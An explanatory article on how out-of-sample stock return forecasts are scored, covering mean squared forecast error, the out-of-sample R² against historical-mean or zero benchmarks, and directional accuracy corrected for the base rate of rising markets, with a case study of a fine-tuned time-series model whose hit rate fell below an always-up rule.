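# Scoring out-of-sample return forecasts: directional accuracy, mean squared forecast error and why the choice matters

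## Excess returns, forecasts and testing on unseen data

A return forecast is a number, fixed in advance, for what an asset will earn over a coming period, such as the next month or year. Economists have worked hardest on forecasting whether the stock market as a whole will earn more than a safe short-term loan, and by how much. Attempts go back about a century. Researchers judge these forecasts by comparing them with the market's actual returns, preferably on data that was not used to build the model. This is hard, partly because stock returns are erratic and partly because there is more than one way to score a forecast.

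### Excess return and the equity premium

An asset's excess return is its return minus the return on a short-term risk-free asset over the same period. In American studies the risk-free asset is nearly always the Treasury bill, a loan of a few months to the federal government. The subtraction removes what an investor could have earned without risk and leaves the reward or penalty for holding the risky asset. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, calculates that US stocks had an excess return of 19.91% in 2024, when they returned 24.88% and three-month bills returned 4.97%.

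Economists call the excess return on the whole stock market the equity premium. Some writers reserve the term for the long-run average, or for the premium investors expect. In forecasting work it usually means the realised excess return for a single period, which is what the forecaster tries to predict.

The equity premium varies widely from year to year. Welch and Goyal (2007) assembled annual US data from 1872 to 2005 for *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2008. For the years before 1920, they estimated the risk-free rate from the rates on commercial paper (short-term company debt), because no short-term risk-free debt existed. Over the full period, the equity premium averaged 4.85% a year, and its standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical year is from the average) was 17.79%, more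 than three and a half times as large. Starting in 1927 gives an average of 6.04% and a standard deviation of 19.17%, and starting in 1965 gives 4.03% and 15.70%.

The premium of stocks over Treasury bills varies widely from year to year. In NYU Stern's *Annual Returns on Stock, T.Bonds and T.Bills*, it was −46.15% in 1931 and +49.02% in 1933, and it was −38.14% in 2008 and +25.80% in 2009. Only six of the 91 years from 1928 to 2018 had a premium near the average, between 2.5% and 7.5%.

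Noise on this scale makes even the average premium hard to estimate. If the years are roughly independent, the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years. For Welch and Goyal's 134 years, that is about 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% range for the true average premium runs from a little under 2% to almost 8%. With only 20 years of data, the standard error would be about 4 points, nearly as large as the premium. The Swiss bank UBS similarly warns its clients that 20 years is too short a period for understanding the risk and return of stocks and bonds.

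### The predictive regression

Forecasters hope that some of this movement is not noise, and that something observable today goes with higher or lower returns tomorrow. Their standard tool is the predictive regression:

return next period = constant + slope × predictor today + error

In symbols, r(t+1) = a + b·x(t) + e(t+1), where r is the excess return, x is the predictor and e is the part of the return that the predictor leaves unexplained. The researcher chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of squared errors over a run of past data (the method of least squares). To forecast, the researcher puts today's value of x into the formula and sets the error to zero. Published candidates for x include interest rates, inflation, market volatility, the volume of new shares companies issue, and several ratios that compare share prices with company accounts.

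The best known of these is the dividend-price ratio. Goyal and Welch (2002), in *Predicting the Equity Premium With Dividend Ratios*, define it as the total dividends that all stocks paid over the year divided by the value of the stock market at the end of the year. (Dividing by the value at the start of the year gives what they call the dividend yield.) If companies paid $3.80 in dividends for every $100 of market value, the ratio is 3.8%. It is high when shares are cheap relative to dividends and low when they are expensive.

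Investors in the tradition of Benjamin Graham and David Dodd, whose textbook on value investing dates from 1934, had long held that a market that is cheap by measures such as the dividend-price ratio will go on to do well. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, recount that academics gave the idea little weight until the 1980s, when several papers found that such ratios were correlated with later returns. A simple theory also supports the idea. In a steady state, where dividends grow at a constant rate G and investors earn a constant return R, the dividend-price ratio equals R − G, which is known as the Gordon growth formula. The return is therefore the ratio plus the growth rate. With a ratio of 4% and growth of 2%, investors earn 6%. If prices fall by a third while dividends and their growth rate stay the same, the ratio rises to 6% and the return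 to 8%.

The formula is a rough guide, since nothing in a real market is constant, but the logic carries over. When investors demand a higher return for holding shares, they pay less for the same dividends. The price drops first, and higher returns follow on average. In *Return Forecasts and Time-Varying Risk Premiums*, Cochrane compares the regression to one of Saturday's weather on Friday's forecast, because the predictor moves with what people expect and does not cause the return. Investors might demand more in bad times because they cannot afford to risk losses, as many could not in December 2008. Or they might be too gloomy in slumps and too cheerful in booms. The two explanations differ on whether the market is rational, but both imply a positive slope.

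Cochrane (2011), in *Discount Rates*, starts from the definition of a return and shows that a high dividend-price ratio today must come before high returns, weak dividend growth or a ratio that is still high later on. The ratio therefore has to forecast at least one of these, but not necessarily next year's return, because the ratio may stay where it is over a single year. Goyal and Welch argue that in recent decades it has mostly forecast its own later values.

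Even a good predictor may explain little of the variation in returns. In an example of Cochrane's, the premium investors can expect averages 5% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so it is sometimes near zero and sometimes near 10%. That difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to hold in shares. But if realised returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, a predictor that tracks the expected premium perfectly accounts for only (4/20)², or 4%, of their variance. A forecaster using it would still typically miss the actual return by almost 20 points.

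### In-sample and out-of-sample

The quickest way to test a predictor is to fit the regression to the whole historical record and see how closely it tracks that record. This is an in-sample test, because it measures performance on the data used to estimate the constant and the slope. It overstates how well the model predicts. Least squares chooses the constant and slope that minimize squared error, and a slope of zero would give the plain average, so the regression's in-sample squared error is never larger than the average's, even if the predictor is unrelated to returns. A researcher who tries enough predictors will also find a few that fit well by luck, a worry that Campbell and Thompson trace through the literature of the 1990s and 2000s.

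It also relies on information that nobody had at the time. A regression over 1926 to 2000 uses the boom of the 1990s to "predict" the returns of the 1950s. Goyal and Welch object that a trader at any date could have estimated the model only on the data then available.

An out-of-sample test stays within that limit. The researcher divides the record into an estimation period, which supplies the first set of coefficients, and an evaluation period, which supplies the returns to forecast (Kolev and Karapandza, 2016). The most common version in this field is the expanding window. The researcher estimates the regression on all data up to date t, forecasts the return for t+1, records the error once that return is known, adds the new observation to the data and repeats the process.

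Using annual data from 1926 to 1990, Goyal and Welch estimate a constant of 0.612 and a slope of 0.176, with both the returns and the ratio in logarithms. Suppose that at the end of 1990 dividends are 3.76% of market value, close to the typical level for the century. The natural logarithm of 0.0376 is about −3.28, so the forecast for 1991 is 0.612 − 0.176 × 3.28 = 0.035, an equity premium of 3.5%. According to figures from NYU Stern, the S&P 500 index of large US companies earned 30.23% in 1991 and bills earned 5.61%, which is an excess return of 21.0% in logarithmic terms. The forecast was therefore 17.5 points too low. The forecaster records that error, re-estimates the constant and slope on data from 1926 to 1991, and forecasts 1992. Repeating this to the end of the record gives a series of errors from forecasts that somebody could have made at the time.

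The in-sample version of the same forecast uses coefficients estimated on data to 2000. Goyal and Welch's constant falls to 0.291 and the slope to 0.070, so a ratio of 3.76% gives a "forecast" of 6.1% for 1991. That is closer to what happened, but the estimates use ten more years of returns, including 1991. The two versions differ much more when the ratio is extreme. At the ratio's lowest point in the sample, around 1.1%, the coefficients estimated to 1990 imply a premium of −17.6% for the year ahead, while those estimated to 2000 imply −2.3%.

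Forecasts can also use later information in less obvious ways. Statistical offices publish a month's inflation figure only in the following month, so Welch and Goyal wait a month before using it. Another predictor, which measures consumption relative to wealth and income, requires a preliminary regression. The economists who proposed it ran that regression on the full sample, so every past value of the predictor depended partly on later data. Welch and Goyal test this version alongside one that uses only the data available at each date.

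They argue for out-of-sample tests partly on practical grounds, since investors can only trade out-of-sample. They also treat the tests as a diagnostic, because a stable relationship should continue to hold in years that weren't used to estimate it. Campbell and Thompson, who responded to the challenge, were less sure how much weight such tests deserve.

### The forecast to beat

With returns this noisy, an error of 17.5 points means little until it is compared with the error of another forecast. The usual benchmark is the historical mean, the average of all past excess returns up to the forecast date. The predictive regression gives this same forecast when its slope is zero. Using the historical mean assumes that the premium will match its past average and that nothing observable today gives a reason to expect otherwise.

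The historical-mean forecast for 1991, calculated from the same NYU Stern figures, is the average logarithmic excess return from 1928 to 1990, which was 5.3%. This forecast was also too low, by just under 16 points. The two forecasts differed by less than 2 points and both missed the outcome by more than 15, so this one year cannot show which method is better. Including 1991 in the average raises the forecast for 1992 only to 5.6%.

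The historical mean is harder to beat than its simplicity suggests. It requires estimating only one number, while the regression requires two, and errors in the estimated slope make the regression's forecasts less accurate. If the predictor is worthless or only slightly useful, the regression can easily do worse than the mean. The mean can also draw on more data. Campbell and Thompson compute theirs from returns going back to 1871, while many predictors begin decades later, and they consider this an advantage that a fair test should preserve.

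However, the historical mean is a flawed estimate of what investors can expect. In *The Price of Risk*, Damodaran reports that at the start of 2026 the historical approach gave premiums from 5.5% to 14.5%, depending on the period, averaging method and risk-free rate. He also objects that a crash lowers the average just when frightened investors demand a higher return for holding shares. If the theory behind the dividend-price ratio is right, a good predictor should outperform the mean at those times.

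Researchers still dispute whether any predictor does so reliably. Welch and Goyal found that most published predictors did not. *Forecasting Stock Returns* (Rapach and Zhou, 2013) surveys the large debate that followed, and *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) revisits the question with 46 variables.

Two scores are commonly used to judge whether one forecast beats another. Directional accuracy, or the hit rate, is the share of periods in which the forecast has the same sign as the realised return. Mean squared forecast error is the average of the squared differences between the forecasts and the realised returns. In the 1991 example, both forecasts and the return were positive, so the forecasts tie on direction, but the historical mean has the smaller squared error. Over many years, the two scores can rank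 forecasts differently, because one set may predict the sign correctly more often while the other has a lower mean squared error.

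## Mean squared forecast error and the out-of-sample R²

Over n periods, the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is

MSFE = (1/n) × Σ (r(t) − f(t))²

Here r(t) is the return and f(t) the forecast for period t. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling and makes an error of 10 points count a hundred times as much as an error of 1 point. The result is in squared percentage points, so many studies report its square root, the root mean squared error, which is in percentage points.

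To compare a model with the historical mean, Campbell and Thompson divide the model's squared errors by the mean's. Their out-of-sample R² is

R² = 1 − Σ (r(t) − f(t))² / Σ (r(t) − m(t))²

where f(t) is the regression's forecast and m(t) is the historical mean, both estimated on data up to period t − 1. This equals one minus the ratio of the two MSFEs. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast that ties with the historical mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit.

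An invented example over four months, in percent, shows the arithmetic:

| Month | Return | Model forecast | Historical mean | Model's squared error | Mean's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.00 | 12.25 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10.24 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.61 | 2.25 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.25 |
| Sum | | | | 24.81 | 29.00 |

The model's MSFE is 24.81/4 = 6.20 and the historical mean's is 29.00/4 = 7.25. Their square roots are 2.49 and 2.69 points. The out-of-sample R² is 1 − 24.81/29.00, or 14.4%.

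Scores on real returns are far smaller. Among the plain regressions that Campbell and Thompson ran on monthly US returns up to 2005, the Treasury bill rate had the highest out-of-sample R², at 0.52%, followed by the gap between long- and short-term Treasury yields, at 0.46%. If forecasts based on the historical mean are typically off by 4.50 percentage points a month, an R² of 0.5% reduces that error to 4.49.

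### Why squared error rewards the conditional mean

The conditional mean is the average return to expect given everything known at the forecast date. For any forecast f made on that information,

expected squared error = variance of the return around its conditional mean + (f − conditional mean)²

The first term is the same for every forecaster. The second is zero only when the forecast equals the conditional mean, so a forecaster minimizes expected MSFE by reporting the conditional mean.

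If the market will return +3% next month with probability 0.7 and −5% with probability 0.3, the mean return is 0.6%. Forecasting 0.6%, a return that cannot occur, gives an expected squared error of 13.4, while forecasting the more likely outcome, +3%, gives a higher error of 19.2.

Squared error suits the study of the equity premium because the premium investors expect is a mean, and least squares, which fits the predictive regression, also minimises squared error. It suits other purposes less well. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that asking for "some" forecast and then scoring it by "some" error measure can lead to badly wrong conclusions. The forecaster must know in advance either the error measure or which feature of the distribution to report.

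### Why a true predictor can score below zero

Forecasters can't observe the conditional mean, so they have to estimate it, and their estimation errors worsen the score. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) write out-of-sample error as the sum of estimation error and irreducible noise. For a regression with one predictor, a short calculation gives the size of the estimation error.

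Suppose returns follow the predictive regression r(t+1) = a + b·x(t) + e(t+1), where the predictor x is rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Let V be the variance of returns and ρ the true R², the share of V that the predictor explains. The error e then has variance (1 − ρ)V. Both forecasters have T months of past data, and returns are otherwise independent from month to month.

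The historical mean ignores the predictor, so it misses all the variation in returns, V. It also has a sampling error, because an average of T returns has variance V/T. Its expected squared error is

V × (1 + 1/T)

The regression misses only e, but it has to estimate two numbers. The constant and the slope each have a sampling variance of about (1 − ρ)V/T. The error in the slope is multiplied by x, whose square averages one, so it adds as much to the forecast error as the constant does. The regression's expected squared error is

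(1 − ρ)V × (1 + 2/T)

Setting the two equal gives the break-even point, ρ = 1/(T + 2). Using the predictor lowers the mean squared error by about ρ of the return variance, while estimating the slope raises it by about 1/T of that variance. A predictor with a true monthly R² of 0.5% breaks even after 198 months, or sixteen and a half years. Before then, a forecaster should expect a larger mean squared error than the historical mean would give, even with the right model and a real predictor.

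Dividing one expected error by the other gives an approximate expected score, (ρ(T + 2) − 1)/(T + 1):

| Months of data (T) | Nothing to predict (ρ = 0) | True R² of 0.5% | True R² of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −1.64% | −1.13% | −0.62% |
| 120 | −0.83% | −0.32% | +0.18% |
| 240 | −0.41% | +0.09% | +0.59% |
| 480 | −0.21% | +0.29% | +0.79% |
| 960 | −0.10% | +0.40% | +0.90% |

With an expanding window, T grows during the test. If the test starts with 240 months of data and ends with 960, the average loss from estimation error is about 0.19% of the variance. With a rolling window of 240 months, the loss stays at 0.42% throughout.

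The column for ρ = 0 shows that a useless predictor is expected to score below zero. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, explain more generally that when the smaller model is true, the larger one adds noise to its forecasts by estimating parameters whose true value is zero. Campbell and Thompson accept that a score of exactly zero is therefore weak evidence that returns are predictable. They leave the point aside because they are asking whether the regressions delivered better forecasts, not whether the true slope is zero. A researcher interested in the slope can use Clark and West's test, which corrects the MSFE for this noise. The Diebold-Mariano test compares the errors without this correction.

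A predictor can have real predictive content and still fail to improve forecasts if its effect is estimated too imprecisely. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, design a test of whether the estimate is precise enough. In the simulations in *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios*, the out-of-sample R² stayed negative even when returns were predictable by construction. *Boundaries of Predictability* proves that when a predictor's signal is close to zero relative to the noise, forecasts built on it do no better than the plain average return. Its authors believe many published predictors have signals this weak.

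The 200-month figure is also optimistic because it assumes that the predictor is, on average, no further from its mean during the test than in the estimation data. Error in the slope adds x² times V/T to the expected squared forecast error, so it adds nine times as much when the predictor is three standard deviations from its past average as when it is one. Slow-moving predictors can stay at such extremes for years, as the dividend-price ratio did in the 1990s, when its very low values produced forecasts of large negative premiums.

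Estimating each additional slope also adds roughly 1/T of the variance to the expected squared forecast error. Campbell and Thompson enter consumption, wealth and labour income as three separate variables, with only 20 years of monthly data for the first forecast, so the three slopes alone add about 3/240, or 1.25%, of the variance. The regression had the highest in-sample R² of all their monthly regressions, 2.60%, and the lowest out-of-sample R², −1.36%. Estimation error may not explain the whole difference, since the relationship may also have changed over time, but Campbell and Thompson do single out the difficulty of estimating three components from a short sample.

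Chen and colleagues extend this reasoning to machine-learning models, which may have more parameters than there are months of data. They derive a quantity L that depends only on the predictors and the estimation method, and show that in large samples

true R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L) / (1 + L)

With one slope, L is about 1/T and the correction is small. With thousands of parameters, the correction can be very large. The paper's own models score below zero on US market returns, yet the formula implies that at least 20% of the variation is predictable in principle. By comparison, the best machine-learning models score 1% to 2% at the monthly horizon.

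That figure is startling, but the proof assumes that the noise in returns is independent over time and has constant variance, whereas stock-market volatility comes in clusters. Even if the bound is right, it implies only that a pattern exists, and an investor would still have to find it. The argument still shows that a negative score from a heavily parameterised model is poor evidence that returns are unpredictable.

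### Zero or the historical mean

Every out-of-sample R² depends on the forecast in its denominator. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, gives planning formulas for a common design outside finance, in which each observation is predicted by a model fitted to all the others. The benchmark there is the mean of the full sample, including the observation being predicted. Such a mean has no estimation cost and even a small unfair advantage, so a regression with one well-behaved predictor breaks even at a true R² of about 3/n, with n observations, and not 1/n. A predictor with a true R² of 0.5% would need about 600 observations instead of 200. (Tipton credits Zevallos and Rubesam, 2026, with the corresponding formulas for rolling and expanding windows.)

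In return forecasting, the main alternative to the historical mean as a benchmark is a forecast of zero, meaning that the asset will earn the same as Treasury bills. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, argue for using zero when the forecasts are of individual stocks. They consider the historical mean sensible for the market as a whole, but a single stock's past average is so noisy that it usually forecasts much worse than zero, which makes it too easy to beat. Their best neural network had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.40% against zero. Measuring the same forecasts against each stock's historical mean raised the R² of all their methods by about three percentage points.

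If the true average excess return is μ, a forecast of zero has an expected squared error of V + μ², because it is wrong by μ on average. The expected squared error of the historical mean is V + V/T. Zero is therefore the harder benchmark to beat when T is less than V/μ², which is one divided by the square of the Sharpe ratio (the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of excess returns).

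For the US market since 1871, Campbell and Thompson calculate a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108, so the historical mean becomes a better forecast than zero after about 86 months, or seven years. A stock with an average excess return of 0.8% a month and a standard deviation of 15% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.053. Its historical mean becomes the better forecast only after about 350 months, or 29 years, which is longer than many companies are listed.

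For the market, then, a forecast of zero is easier to beat than the historical mean. A forecaster who knew the true average premium, but not how it changes, would earn a monthly R² of about 1.2% against zero. That is more than twice what the Treasury bill rate earned against the historical mean. A positive R² against zero may therefore show only that stocks return more than bills on average.

For a given asset, changing the benchmark moves all the models' scores up or down together but cannot change their ranking, because every model's MSFE is divided by the same number. The ranking can in principle change when scores are averaged over several assets. To check this, *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) repeats its results for 17 industry portfolios with the historical mean as the benchmark, and finds the relative performance of its models much the same.

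"Historical mean" does not always refer to the same forecast. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that it is the right benchmark for machine-learning forecasts of the market. They study ridge regression, which fits many predictors while penalising large slopes, and prove that if all the true slopes are zero, the best penalty is infinite. The forecast then equals the historical average. In their tests, a model with 12,000 constructed predictors had an out-of-sample R² between −2% and 0% against that average, depending on the penalty and the period.

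Guo and colleagues, however, average only over the estimation window, which is the latest 12 months in their main results. By the formula above, a 12-month mean adds 1/12 of the return variance, or 8.3%, to the expected squared error. If returns were unpredictable, a century-long average would score about +7.6% against it. The comparison is still fair in the sense that the model and the benchmark use the same 12 months, but a score of zero is much easier to reach in these tests than in Campbell and Thompson's. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) uses a mean over the latest 400 observations, which adds only 0.25%, so its benchmark falls between the two.

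Campbell and Thompson's mean, by contrast, goes back to 1871 however recent the predictor is. Their Treasury bill data begin in 1920 and the forecasts in 1940, when the regression had 240 months of data and the mean had about 830. The bill rate then needed a true R² of about 0.71% to break even, compared with 0.41% if the mean had also used only 240 months. This handicap shrinks as data accumulate, but it makes the bill rate's positive score over the whole period more impressive than the same score against a mean that also began in 1920.

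### How much one month can count

Squared error gives extreme months great weight. In October 1987, the US stock market lost about 22% relative to Treasury bills. A forecast of +0.5% for that month would have been off by about 22.5 percentage points, a squared error of about 506.

Welch and Goyal's standard deviation of 15.70% a year for 1965 to 2005 is equivalent to about 4.5% a month, so an ordinary month contributes a squared error of about 20.5. In a decade with 119 ordinary months and October 1987, the ordinary months contribute about 2,440 in total. October 1987 contributes 506, which is 17% of the decade's MSFE and as much as 25 ordinary months.

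It also affects the comparison between forecasts. In any month, a model's gain over the benchmark is

(r − m)² − (r − f)² = (f − m) × (2r − f − m)

The gain in squared error is roughly twice the return multiplied by the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose the historical mean forecast +0.5% for October 1987 and a model forecast −0.5%. Both forecasts were far off, but the model's squared error was lower by 44 squared percentage points. Over the decade, that one month raises the model's out-of-sample R² by 1.5 percentage points, about three times the score of a good monthly predictor. If the model had forecast +1.5% instead, its squared error would have been higher than the historical mean's by almost the same amount. Over 50 years of data, the effect falls to about a third of a percentage point, still large compared with typical scores. A plot of the cumulative errors over time, like those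 in Welch and Goyal's study, shows how much of a model's score comes from a few such months.

Extreme observations also affect estimation, because least squares minimises squared errors. *Predictability Hidden by Anomalous Observations* (2016) compares a conventional test of predictive regressions with one designed to resist outliers. In one regression for 1955 to 2000, the two methods gave nearly identical slopes, 0.0301 and 0.0305, but the slope was statistically significant at the 5% level only with the resistant method.

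### Absolute error as the milder alternative

Mean absolute error averages the size of the errors without squaring them, so a miss of 22.5 points counts five times as much as a miss of 4.5 points, rather than 25 times as much. If ordinary monthly returns follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation as before, the average absolute error is about 3.6 points. October 1987 then accounts for 5% of the decade's total absolute error, compared with 17% of its total squared error.

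Switching from squared to absolute error also changes which forecast is best, because the median of the return distribution (the value that the return is equally likely to exceed or fall short of) minimizes expected absolute error, while the mean minimizes expected squared error. In the earlier example, with a 70% chance of +3% and a 30% chance of −5%, the median is +3%. Forecasting it gives an expected absolute error of 2.4 percentage points, against 3.4 for the mean. The best forecast for the same month therefore depends on the score, even when the forecaster knows the exact probabilities.

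Gneiting uses a simulation of 100,000 days to show how badly a mismatch between forecast and error measure can mislead. A "statistician" forecasts the true conditional mean of a volatile asset value, while a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician has a clearly lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The asset's value is usually small and occasionally very large, so its median is less than half its mean, and a constant low guess happens to be closer to the median. When the statistician forecasts the median instead, the mean absolute error falls to 0.86.

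Market returns are less lopsided than that asset's, so the choice between squared and absolute error usually matters less. Welch and Goyal tried mean absolute error in earlier drafts and found similar results. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* calculates its out-of-sample R² with both squared and absolute errors for 487 forecasts, and the same two types of model are the most reliable overall. The choice still matters for interpretation. If large losses are more common than equally large gains, the median return lies above the mean, and a forecaster judged on absolute error has a reason to forecast a higher premium than investors should expect on average.

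## Directional accuracy and the base rate of rising markets

The hit rate ignores the size of errors. When the actual return is +12%, forecasts of +0.1% and +11% score the same because both have the right sign.

An invented record of 100 yearly forecasts shows what goes into it. "Rose" means that the market's excess return was positive.

| | Market rose | Market fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast up | 40 | 18 | 58 |
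| Forecast down | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The forecaster made 40 correct up calls and 20 correct down calls over 100 years, a hit rate of 60%. This is higher than the 50% expected from a coin toss but lower than the hit rate of the always-up rule, which predicts a rise every year. The market rose in 62 of the 100 years, so that rule would have scored 62%. Its hit rate always equals the base rate, the share of periods with a positive return.

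The always-up rule is the directional counterpart of the historical mean. The average excess return is positive over any long US record, so a forecaster who uses the historical mean predicts a rise every time.

Forecasters with no skill can also raise their hit rate just by being optimistic. If the base rate is p and a forecaster says "up" a share q of the time, with no relation to what follows, then

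expected hit rate = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If the market rises in 62% of periods, a forecaster with no skill can expect to be right 50% of the time by saying "up" half the time, 57% by saying it 80% of the time, and 62% by always saying it. A comparison with 50% is fair only if the forecaster says "up" half the time or the market rises half the time.

### How often the market rises

In Welch and Goyal's data for 1927 to 2005, the annual premium has a mean of 6.04% and a standard deviation of 19.17%, so zero is 6.04/19.17 = 0.315 standard deviations below the mean. If annual premiums follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share above zero is Φ(0.315), or 62%, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve to the left of the point z standard deviations above its mean.

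The actual share was slightly higher. In NYU Stern's figures, stocks beat Treasury bills in 50 of the 78 years from 1928 to 2005 (64%), and in 61 of the 91 years to 2018 (67%). The raw return on stocks, before subtracting the bill rate, was positive in 66 of the 91 years (73%). The five extra years are 1960, 1970, 1978, 1984 and 1994, when stocks rose but earned less than bills. A Wealth of Common Sense's *The Ups and the Downs of the Stock Market* (2026) gives a similar figure for raw returns, 73 of the last 99 years if the gains of 2026 hold. Using the raw-return share as the base rate for forecasts of excess returns makes the benchmark too high.

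Shorter periods have lower base rates. In the economist Robert Shiller's data, 718 of the 1,828 months since 1871 had negative returns, according to the personal-finance blog Best Interest, so 61% were at zero or above. The share for month-end excess returns is probably lower, because these are raw returns and Shiller's prices are monthly averages, which smooth out some of the declines. Crestmont Research's *Percentage Positive and Negative Days Across Various Periods* (2025) reports that the S&P 500 rose on 53.7% of days from 1951 to 2024. The share was 59.7% in 2019 and 43.0% in 2022, so a rule that always predicts a rise would have looked skilful in 2019 and worse than a coin toss in 2022.

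The chance of a positive excess return rises with the forecast horizon. If monthly excess returns are independent and normally distributed, their mean grows in proportion to the number of months and their standard deviation grows with its square root, so the Sharpe ratio also grows with the square root. Starting from Campbell and Thompson's monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108, the chance of a positive excess return is 54% over one month, 65% over a year, 80% over five years and 88% over ten. A forecaster with no skill could therefore expect an 80% hit rate on five-year forecasts by always predicting a positive excess return.

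### Correcting for the base rate

The simplest correction is to subtract the always-up rule's hit rate over the same periods from the forecast's hit rate. In the invented record, this gives 60% − 62% = −2 percentage points.

That forecaster's calls did separate better years from worse ones, however. The market rose after 40 of the 58 up calls, or 69%, but after only 22 of the 42 down calls, or 52%. The calls were right less often than the always-up rule because the market still rose slightly more often than it fell after down calls.

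Balanced accuracy shows this. It averages the share of rises that the forecaster called correctly (40/62, or 64.5%) and the share of falls (20/38, or 52.6%), which gives 58.6%. The always-up rule gets every rise right and every fall wrong, so it scores 50%, which is also the expected score of any forecaster whose calls are unrelated to the outcome.

The Matthews correlation codes "up" as 1 and "down" as 0, for forecasts and outcomes alike, and takes the ordinary correlation between the two series. In terms of the table, it is

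(40 × 20 − 18 × 22) / √(58 × 42 × 62 × 38) = 0.17

The score is 1 for calls that are always right, about 0 for calls unrelated to the market's direction, and −1 for calls that are always wrong. The always-up rule never produces a "down" call, so the formula divides by zero, and its score is 0 by convention.

Balanced accuracy and the hit rate also reward different calls. To get the most hits, a forecaster should say "up" whenever the chance of a rise exceeds 50%. For balanced accuracy the threshold is the base rate, because falls are rarer and each correct down call counts for more. If the base rate is 62% and the chance of a rise this year is 55%, "up" is the better call for the hit rate and "down" for balanced accuracy. A forecaster with some skill can therefore score fewer hits than the always-up rule, and following calls with a balanced accuracy above 50% can still earn less than staying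 invested.

Another approach is to test whether a model can predict if the return will be above its historical mean, rather than above zero. A forecast is correct if it falls on the same side of the mean as the return. If returns follow a bell curve, about half of them will be above the mean, so 50% is a sensible benchmark again. In NYU Stern's data, the premium was above the period's average of 7.9% in 50 of the 91 years, or 55%, compared with 67% above zero. Some imbalance remains because a few terrible years pull the average below the median. The out-of-sample R² also uses the historical mean as its benchmark, so a model can score above zero only if its forecasts differ from the mean.

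### An 80% hit rate below the base rate

Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, traces an apparent success to the base rate. The project tuned TimesFM, a Google model pretrained on many kinds of time series, to forecast individual stock prices. It used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. An early version seemed to get the direction right about 80% of the time. Later versions, tuned separately for each sector, dropped toward 50%, but Cheung treated the 80% figure as the suspicious one.

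To recreate the original conditions, Cheung trained a model on the rising market from 2014 to 2023 and tested it on 2024 to 2026, using stocks that were not in the training data:

| Horizon (trading days) | Always-up rule | Tuned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68.4% | 55.9% | −12.5 |
| 32 | 62.9% | 52.6% | −10.3 |
| 64 | 63.6% | 53.0% | −10.6 |
| 128 | 70.4% | 62.6% | −7.8 |

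At 128 days, roughly six months, the model's directional accuracy was 62.6%, better than a coin toss but below the 70.4% achieved by predicting a rise every time. The original figure of 77.8% came from only about 45 forecast windows, and Cheung could not reproduce it on the full set of stocks.

The main test was broader. Cheung trained and tested the model three times, each time with a longer training period, on 2020 to 2022, 2022 to 2024 and 2024 to 2026. A separate stretch of data between training and test decided when to stop training. The test covered two groups of stocks, the S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100, and the headline results are for 107 and 24 stocks respectively that were never in the training data. Averaged over the three periods, the differences from the always-up rule, in percentage points, were:

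| Horizon (trading days) | S&P 500, tuned | S&P 500, untuned | Nasdaq-100, tuned | Nasdaq-100, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.4 | −2.4 | +3.6 | −4.7 |
| 4 | −0.9 | −2.2 | +6.1 | −0.7 |
| 8 | +0.2 | −7.4 | −2.4 | −5.3 |
| 16 | +1.9 | −2.8 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| 32 | −0.5 | −8.0 | +0.1 | −6.2 |
| 64 | −1.7 | −5.9 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| 128 | −1.7 | −12.5 | −8.1 | −15.1 |

The tuned model's accuracy mostly differs little from that of the always-up rule, and the margins of error for the differences include zero at every horizon. Its best result, a gain of 6.1 points at four days on the Nasdaq-100, was not matched on the S&P 500. The untuned model is less accurate than the always-up rule everywhere. Tuning by sector reduced accuracy. At 128 days on the S&P 500, the sector versions were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the single tuned model and 65.8% for the always-up rule.

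Tuning made the price forecasts more accurate but gave the model no advantage in directional accuracy. On the S&P 500, the mean absolute error fell from 16.31 to 15.15, slightly better than the 15.56 of a naive rising forecast. On the Nasdaq-100, it fell from 26.44 to 25.15, slightly worse than the naive forecast's 24.91.

Cheung lists several limits. Both groups contain only current members of their index, so companies that failed or dropped out are missing, which inflates the base rate. This survivorship bias favours a rule that always predicts "up" over a model that sometimes predicts "down", and restoring the missing companies might narrow the gap. The 128-day results also rest on few observations, because the forecast windows do not overlap and a two-year test holds only about four per stock. Stocks also tend to rise and fall together. Cheung therefore claims no statistical significance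 for the directional results at that horizon. All the results come from a single random seed.

It was wrong to compare the early 80% hit rate with a coin toss, whatever the size of these biases. It is less certain whether the tuned model has any directional information, because a model can have a little and still have a hit rate at or below the base rate.

### Volatility and the chance of a rise

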